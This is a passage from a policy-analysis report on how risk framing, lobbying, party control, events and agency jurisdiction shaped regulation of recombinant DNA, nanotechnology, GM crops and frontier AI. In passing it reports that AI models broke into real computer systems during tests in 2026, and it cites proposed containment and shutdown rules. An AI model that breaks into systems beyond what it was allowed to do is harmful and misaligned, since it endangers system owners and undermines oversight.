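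Near-term harm framing therefore produced more rules than catastrophic framing did, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. Nanoparticles were on sale and regulators could test them, whereas nobody had built a self-replicating machine. The EU could also add the new requirements to a general chemicals law it had adopted in 2006, which required companies to provide safety data. Officials might have written much the same rules even if Drexler had never written his book. But the British government had asked for the 2004 report amid publicity about grey goo, including concern from Prince Charles, so fear of grey goo may have drawn attention to nearer-term harms that regulators could deal with.

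### Genetically modified crops

Genetic engineering was laboratory work in the 1970s, but in the 1980s companies began testing modified plants in fields. Suppose two varieties of maize tolerate the same weedkiller. A breeder produced one by exposing seeds to chemicals and selecting useful mutations, and a company produced the other by inserting a bacterial gene. If a regulator judges the plants by what they do, both may need similar checks, but if it treats gene insertion as a reason for extra checks, only the second needs special approval.

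The United States officially chose the first approach. In 1986 the White House issued the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which held that existing laws were mostly sufficient and that agencies should judge products by their characteristics. The Department of Agriculture would handle plant pests, the Environmental Protection Agency pesticides, and the Food and Drug Administration food. In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration announced that it would treat most food from modified plants like other food, and asked companies to consult the agency voluntarily before selling such food.

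The European Community, the EU's predecessor, chose the second approach in a 1990 directive. Anyone who wanted to release a genetically modified organism needed approval first, while organisms made by older methods, such as chemical mutation, were exempt. Fredrickson, writing as the European rules were taking shape, treated them as part of the aftermath of Asilomar. He also recorded that the US Environmental Protection Agency was refusing to attend meetings of the committee that coordinated biotechnology policy until the committee was reformed.

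The American approach fits innovation framing, in which genetic engineering is another tool for plant breeders. The European approach treats the technique itself as a source of risks that scientists may not yet understand. Neither system fit its framing completely. The US Department of Agriculture usually had authority over a modified plant because its developer had used DNA from a plant pest, often a soil bacterium that carries genes into plant cells. A company that inserted the same gene by another method could sometimes avoid review, so the technique mattered in the United States too.

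The two approaches had very different results. More than 90 per cent of the maize, soybeans and cotton that American farmers plant is now genetically modified. The EU approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004, after several governments refused to support approvals. Its 2003 laws require labels on food with genetically modified content, except for accidental or technically unavoidable traces of up to 0.9 per cent of an ingredient. Since 2015 individual EU countries have been able to ban cultivation on their own territory. European farmers grow essentially one modified crop, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

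The original definitions also determined how governments treated gene editing, which their drafters hadn't foreseen. Gene editing can make small changes to a plant's DNA without leaving any foreign gene behind. In 2016 the US Department of Agriculture said that a mushroom edited to resist browning didn't need its review. Two years later the EU's Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited plants were genetically modified organisms and had to go through the full approval process.

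The EU chose to regulate the process of genetic modification in 1990, six years before the food scare that is often used to explain the difference. In March 1996 the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people through beef, and the first shipments of modified soybeans arrived later that year. Europeans' distrust of their regulators after the scare can explain why policy hardened, but not the earlier choice. *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), by the political scientist David Vogel, found that American rules on many health and environmental risks were generally stricter than European ones until about 1990, after which the positions reversed. If he is right, the framing of crops partly reflected a wider political change.

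Both systems have since changed. American food companies have had to disclose bioengineered ingredients since 2022. In December 2025, more than 30 years after the EU first regulated genetically modified organisms, its negotiators provisionally agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from most of the older rules.

### How the cases compare with AI

In most of these cases, officials dealt with the part of a problem that fitted their existing rules or programmes. NIH could attach safety conditions to grants, health agencies could buy vaccines, and chemical regulators could demand toxicity tests. Broader worries about weapons, ownership or self-replication led to a study or no action. Europe's directive on modified crops is the main exception, because it created a new approval system for an entire technique.

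The broader worries were not necessarily foolish. The engineered epidemics that scientists feared in 1975 never happened, but Fredrickson warns against judging the Asilomar conference by that outcome, because nobody there could have known it. The same caution applies to AI. Concern about recombinant DNA faded as reassuring evidence came in, and concern about grey goo faded because nobody built the machines. But in 2026, AI models broke into real computer systems during tests, which made some of the fears about AI more plausible.

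Cobb, who attended a fiftieth anniversary meeting at Asilomar in 2025, argues that people should debate a technology before it is commercialised, and that large financial interests have already made it too late to do much to restrict AI. In 1975, by contrast, the biotechnology industry barely existed, although the patent application shows that people expected profits. Cobb's conclusion is too strong, because California, New York and Illinois have since passed or started to enforce laws on frontier models. But companies did help to weaken some of those laws, which is consistent with his argument.

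AI researchers have tried to copy Asilomar. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that the conference's real legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves, which people now celebrate as a model for other fields. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers to the same conference centre, where they agreed on principles for the technology. But the biologists of 1975 had already stopped some of their own experiments, and most depended on a public funder that could punish anyone who broke the rules. Private companies pay for most frontier AI models, so no government agency has the same power over their developers.

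The argument over federal preemption is closer to the current debate about AI. Universities in 1977 wanted a national law partly to avoid differing local rules, much as AI companies do now. A bill strong enough to justify overriding those rules was likely to impose duties the universities disliked, and AI companies face the same difficulty. Congress did not impose the duties or override the local rules.

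Biodefence funding lasted long after the attacks that prompted it, which is somewhat encouraging for people who want money for AI security. But those attacks killed people, and the government could respond by buying products from drug companies. Testing AI models costs far less and has no equivalent group of suppliers to lobby for it. Biological weapons prevention also received under 2 per cent of the biodefence money, which suggests that little of an AI security budget might go to keeping dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands.

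Congress connected nanotechnology with AI in 2003, when it listed AI that exceeds human capacity among the concerns researchers should consider. It funded far more nanotechnology development than safety research, and the American AI plan of 2025 has a similar balance.

The dispute over crops resembles a choice legislators are now making about AI. California's frontier laws cover models based on how they were made, specifically how much computing was used to train them. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that smaller models might be just as dangerous, which is close to the American argument for judging crops by their traits. A computing threshold is easy to check, as gene insertion was in 1990. If developers learn to build equally capable models with much less computing, legislators will have to decide whether to change the definition, and Europe's experience with crops suggests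 that this could take a long time.

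## Other explanations: lobbying, party, events and which agency is in charge

Lobbying, party politics, accidents and agencies' existing powers all affected the rules for older technologies. Any of these could also explain a decision about AI that seems to follow from a framing. Such an explanation rules out a framing effect only if the government would have made the same decision however people described the risk. If companies won a law by spreading a framing, or a government put a particular agency in charge because of one, framing was still part of the cause.

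### How companies promoted the race with China

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the race framing to 2017, when China published its AI development plan. According to the article, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that year that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash programme to build AI as capable as people, and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified to senators because a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned them that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese companies.

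Companies also cited China when they wanted public money or opposed regulation. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, pressed for a bigger Pentagon AI budget. The Pentagon's request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won contracts. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, expected companies to answer worries about jobs and children with "But what about China?" (Fortune, 2025).

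This history shows that companies promoted race framing, sometimes years before the decisions they wanted, but not that officials would have decided differently without it. China had announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the Pentagon had its own reasons to buy the technology. But Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that you could "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. If lobbyists believe this, they are paying to spread a framing because they expect it to work, and lobbying is one way framing gets into law.

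Framing can't explain everything that companies won. Companies used race framing to argue both for and against chip controls, and it was popular under both President Biden and President Trump. Biden's officials mostly agreed with Anthropic, which supports the controls. Several of Trump's advisers agreed with Nvidia, which opposes the controls, and had close ties to investors and companies that shared Nvidia's view. The change in chip policy therefore probably had more to do with who was advising each president than with framing.

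### What companies and the public asked for in 2025

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain, and it later published 10,068 replies. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 of them closely for their Harvard study, *The People Have Spoken*. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, to sort the full set by type of sender and assign each reply up to two of six outlooks, such as "accelerationist" or "safety advocate". In an early test, an OpenAI model chose the same outlook about 85 per cent of the time, though two models can make the same mistake.

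The researchers discarded 485 replies as unserious, off topic or vague. The rest came from large technology companies (16), smaller ones and their investors (249), and "civil society" (9,318). The last group mixed individuals, campaigners, trade associations and companies outside technology, such as JPMorgan. Most technology companies wanted American leadership, new infrastructure and light regulation, and many wanted federal law to override state AI laws. Among the large developers, only Anthropic made safety a priority. Civil rights groups wanted audits for bias and legal remedies for people harmed by AI.

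The Harvard team published its study a month before the plan came out, so it shows what each group requested but not whose requests the White House adopted. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, later compared 755 organizations' comments with the finished plan. The plan included popular requests for AI training, data centres, energy and cooperation with industry. It left out guidance on copyright, a national privacy law and limits on high-risk uses, which were also common requests. Nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who commented were worried about copyright. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) used software to compare topics and also found that the plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns.

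In *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a student paper from Georgetown University, Dinesh found specific matches between companies' requests and the plan. OpenAI had asked for exemptions from federal environmental reviews, Meta had asked for a nationwide permit for data centres, and the plan contained versions of both. Dinesh also credits Meta with the plan's support for open models, which anyone can download, arguing that no other leading AI company had discussed them. That inference is weak, since Carvão and colleagues quote both OpenAI and IBM on the subject.

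The detailed matches suggest that officials borrowed ideas from companies, but they are weaker evidence that lobbying changed the plan's overall direction. In January, before anyone sent a comment, Trump had ordered officials to remove barriers to American AI leadership, so the government and the companies already wanted many of the same things.

Failed requests are more informative than successful ones. Google, OpenAI and Meta wanted to loosen parts of the export controls, while Anthropic wanted to strengthen them. The White House promised stricter enforcement. By Dinesh's count, Meta had spent $90.9 million on federal lobbying since 2020 and Anthropic had spent $1.4 million, so spending would have predicted the wrong result. According to Georgetown Law, the plan also disappointed the industry by leaving open whether training AI on copyrighted work counts as legal "fair use".

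Security framing may explain the plan's promise on export controls better than lobbying. But the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China that same summer. So a company could fail to get what it wanted in the plan and still win the decision that affected its revenue.

### Lobbying and election money in 2025 and 2026

AI companies and their investors paid for two opposing networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. One of them, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a federal law that overrides state rules. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that it started in August 2025 with around $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another major donor.

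The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's non-profit arm in February 2026. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the non-profit millions on condition that it not spend the money on elections. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), AI developers and a few wealthy individuals gave industry-affiliated groups more than $180 million in total before the midterms.

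The companies spent much less on lobbying federal officials. The table's figures for the first half of 2026 come from digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarizes a *Financial Times* report. Its figure for Meta's third-quarter spending comes from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

| Company | Period in 2026 | Federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
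| Google | January to June | About $6.5 million |
| Microsoft | January to June | About $5 million |
| Anthropic | January to June | $3.53 million |
| OpenAI | January to June | $2.22 million |
| Meta | July to September | $5.9 million |

Not all of this lobbying concerned AI. Dinesh found that only about a fifth of the bills that eight companies lobbied on in 2024 had AI or a related term in the title. Spending totals are also a poor guide to influence. Anthropic spent more than Nvidia in the second quarter of 2026 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*), but Nvidia's chief executive can talk to the president directly.

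Election spending produced few clear victories. By late October the two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, had spent $50.7 million on primaries. Of that, $21.3 million went to supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

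Most of the candidates the networks backed won their primaries. CNBC counted 25 wins among Leading the Future's 28 candidates, but a group can get a good record by backing favourites. In the general election, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that pro-AI groups struggled to turn money into victories as Democrats won control of Congress.

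The millions of dollars spent against Bores might still have deterred other legislators from sponsoring similar bills, and researchers can't count bills that nobody wrote. Companies also lobby more when regulation seems likely. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) describes a rise in lobbying spending in the third quarter as the industry faced bipartisan criticism and possible new rules. A simple comparison could therefore show the most lobbying around the strictest bills even if lobbying had weakened them.

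### Who gains from talk of catastrophe

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects arguments that AI companies might benefit from catastrophic framing, but does not test them. For example, warnings may attract investment, help companies recruit staff, and justify costly rules that smaller competitors can't afford. Swoboda and colleagues later found little support for several of the paper's arguments, including the one about investment.

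The companies' behaviour gives the claim only limited support. If catastrophic framing were useful to them, more of them would have used it in their comments on the 2025 plan. Several large developers opposed SB 1047, and the state laws on frontier models put most duties on the biggest companies, which does little to protect them from small rivals.

Anthropic is the critics' best example. It has a reputation for safety to maintain, the California law it endorsed largely required things it already did, and the export controls it supports would hold back Chinese competitors. But a company that sincerely believed its own warnings would probably ask for the same policies, so these benefits aren't evidence of bad faith.

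Critics make a similar claim about donors who fear a catastrophe. Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. It also helped fund the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. *Transformer*, whose main funder is the same foundation, cites a *WIRED* report that traced the 2022 chip controls to several people who had overlapped at CSET and a White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had researched existential risk at Oxford.

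The evidence for donor influence is more specific than the evidence that companies gain from catastrophic framing, because it concerns named people, their jobs and a particular decision. It doesn't show that the money changed anyone's views, and the government might have hired the same experts anyway. A national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had also recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in 2021. Even if donors worried about catastrophe influenced the controls, officials justified the controls with security framing.

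The donors' interests also overlap with those of some companies. Open Philanthropy once gave OpenAI $30 million, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. The donors' influence also depended on who held office. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on the first day of his second term, and the network of investors around his advisers became more important.

### Party positions and party leaders

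The gap between the parties on AI varies with the framing, which suggests that party loyalty alone does not decide AI policy. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes a scorecard that used votes and public statements to rate every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). The party averages were close on safety, jobs and the economy, regulation, and national security. They were far apart only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

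Party was therefore a weak predictor of most positions on AI in Congress in 2026. But the parties can have similar averages even when each is deeply split, and politicians risk less by making a statement than by voting. Votes also crossed party lines. The American Prospect describes the proposed ban on state AI laws as a Big Tech effort, yet both Republicans and Democrats voted to remove it.

Party seems to matter more when a framing involves an older political dispute. Republicans in Washington attacked Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, while Republican-led states passed laws to protect children from chatbots. Chueri and Törnberg also found large ideological differences in how parliamentarians talk about AI and work. Framing and party can therefore work together, because the harm a framing emphasizes affects whether legislators see a bill as partisan.

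Party leaders can also stop a bill that has support in both parties. In *Setting the Agenda* (2005), the political scientists Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins used more than a century of House votes to argue that majority leaders keep bills off the floor when most of their own members oppose them. Recorded votes therefore make the majority party look more united than it is. The three main frontier-model bills of September 2026 each had a Republican sponsor, but Republican leaders gave none of them time.

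This kind of control comes closest to ruling out a framing effect, because the way a risk is described can't change the result of a vote that is never held. The change of control in January 2027 is a chance to test this explanation. If the same bills then advance with the same framing, the previous leaders were probably the obstacle, although the president can still veto the bills.

### How much depends on events

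The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied focusing events in *After Disaster* (1997), comparing news coverage and congressional debate after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Some types of disaster drew much more attention than others. An organized group of scientists and engineers had proposals to promote after earthquakes. Hurricanes were also very destructive, but there was no comparable group for them, and they changed the debate less.

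An event can also get a long-stalled proposal passed. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year, after arguing about oil spill liability for more than a decade.

The AI hacks of 2026 seem to have had a similar effect in California, where Governor Newsom returned to ideas he had rejected when the risks were only predicted. Events explain the timing of such decisions better than framing does. They explain less about the content, because politicians used the same hacks to argue for containment rules, shutdown powers and spending on cyber defence. Framing can affect what kind of problem officials think an event reveals.

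Policy can also change without a focusing event. Opposition to data centres grew without a single dramatic accident, and 7 in 10 Americans told Gallup in May 2026 that they didn't want one in their community, according to Newsweek. In November, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. These votes were real decisions, unlike survey answers, and near-term harm framing is a plausible explanation for them. But people who expected higher electricity bills may have recognised the problem without a campaign.

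### Which agency takes charge

A framing can affect policy by changing which institution handles an issue. *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, uses nuclear power as one example of this process. In the 1950s many Americans saw it as a source of cheap energy, and the Atomic Energy Commission and a joint committee of Congress both promoted it. As critics drew attention to safety, other committees, courts and state regulators became involved, which gave the critics more places to challenge the industry. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave safety regulation to a separate agency.

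The proposals of 2026 would give frontier models to four very different bodies.

| Body | Proposed by | What it can already do |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Commerce | Obernolte and Trahan | Test models by agreement through CAISI, write voluntary standards, license exports |
| Department of Energy | Hawley and Blumenthal | Use its national laboratories' supercomputers and experience with classified weapons research |
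| Department of Homeland Security | Lieu and Moran | Help infrastructure operators defend against attacks, mostly through voluntary cooperation |
| National Security Agency | Trump's June order | Use classified intelligence and its own expertise in hacking |

An agency's existing powers matter most when a president acts alone, because an executive order can't give it new legal authority over companies. The June order therefore combined a classified test with voluntary access to models. Congress can grant new powers, as Lieu and Moran's bill would do by letting the government order shutdowns. But an agency still needs suitable staff, and officials used to voluntary cooperation may be slow to punish companies.

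None of these proposals puts the Federal Trade Commission in charge, though it can already sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices. A sponsor who saw a frontier model mainly as a cause of fraud would naturally choose the FTC. That framing would likely lead to penalties after customers were harmed, while a security agency would probably try to test the model before release.

All three bills deal with catastrophic dangers but name different departments, so framing alone doesn't determine which department a bill names. Sponsors may prefer a department that a friendly committee oversees. In *Turf Wars* (1997), the political scientist David King described how members of Congress write bills so that the bills go to a favourable committee. A sponsor could do this by adjusting both the framing and the agency.

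Companies also try to influence which agency takes charge. According to Carvão and colleagues, Anthropic asked the White House to keep the AI Safety Institute in Commerce and have it develop security tests with the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon. Anthropic also favoured compulsory testing if there was evidence of critical national security risks. Dinesh reports that OpenAI wanted a single "front door" to the government and a voluntary partnership. Both companies used security arguments, but they wanted the government to have different powers over them.

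### A study that could separate the causes

Researchers could start with an experiment that changes only a bill's framing. They could write a model bill requiring frontier developers to report serious incidents and offer it to all of the roughly 7,300 American state legislators. Each legislator would get one of four accurate summaries, stressing catastrophe, harm to identifiable people, foreign attacks or the race with China. The duties, penalties and agency would be identical, and the researchers would count how many legislators agreed to sponsor the bill for each summary.

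Each version would reach about 1,825 legislators. If 5 per cent agreed under one framing, the experiment would have a good chance of detecting a rise to 7 per cent under another, but could easily miss a smaller rise. The results might also be weaker if legislators compared their summaries. Assigning a single framing to each state would reduce that problem but leave only 50 states to compare.

The researchers would also need to follow real bills for several years to see which ones passed. They could code each sponsor's framing from speeches and press releases, and score the bill's content separately. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for scoring how strongly a policy emphasizes safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. The researchers would add records of lobbying, party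 control and committee assignments.

After a serious AI incident, researchers could compare bills that legislators had already introduced. If such incidents raise support regardless of framing, bills that impose similar duties should gain about the same amount. If framing matters, bills whose framing fits the incident should gain more. To separate framing from lobbying, researchers could compare bills that impose the same duties and face the same corporate opponents but describe the risk differently.

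To study the role of committees and agencies, researchers can compare bills sent to the same committee. If framings lead to different results overall but similar results within each committee, they may work mainly by determining where bills go. Sponsors could still have chosen committees for reasons that nobody recorded. Federal lobbying reports also leave out information, since they list the bills that lobbyists discussed but not what they said about them. To fill these gaps, researchers would need to interview legislators' staff soon after each decision, before the people involved settle on a convenient explanation.
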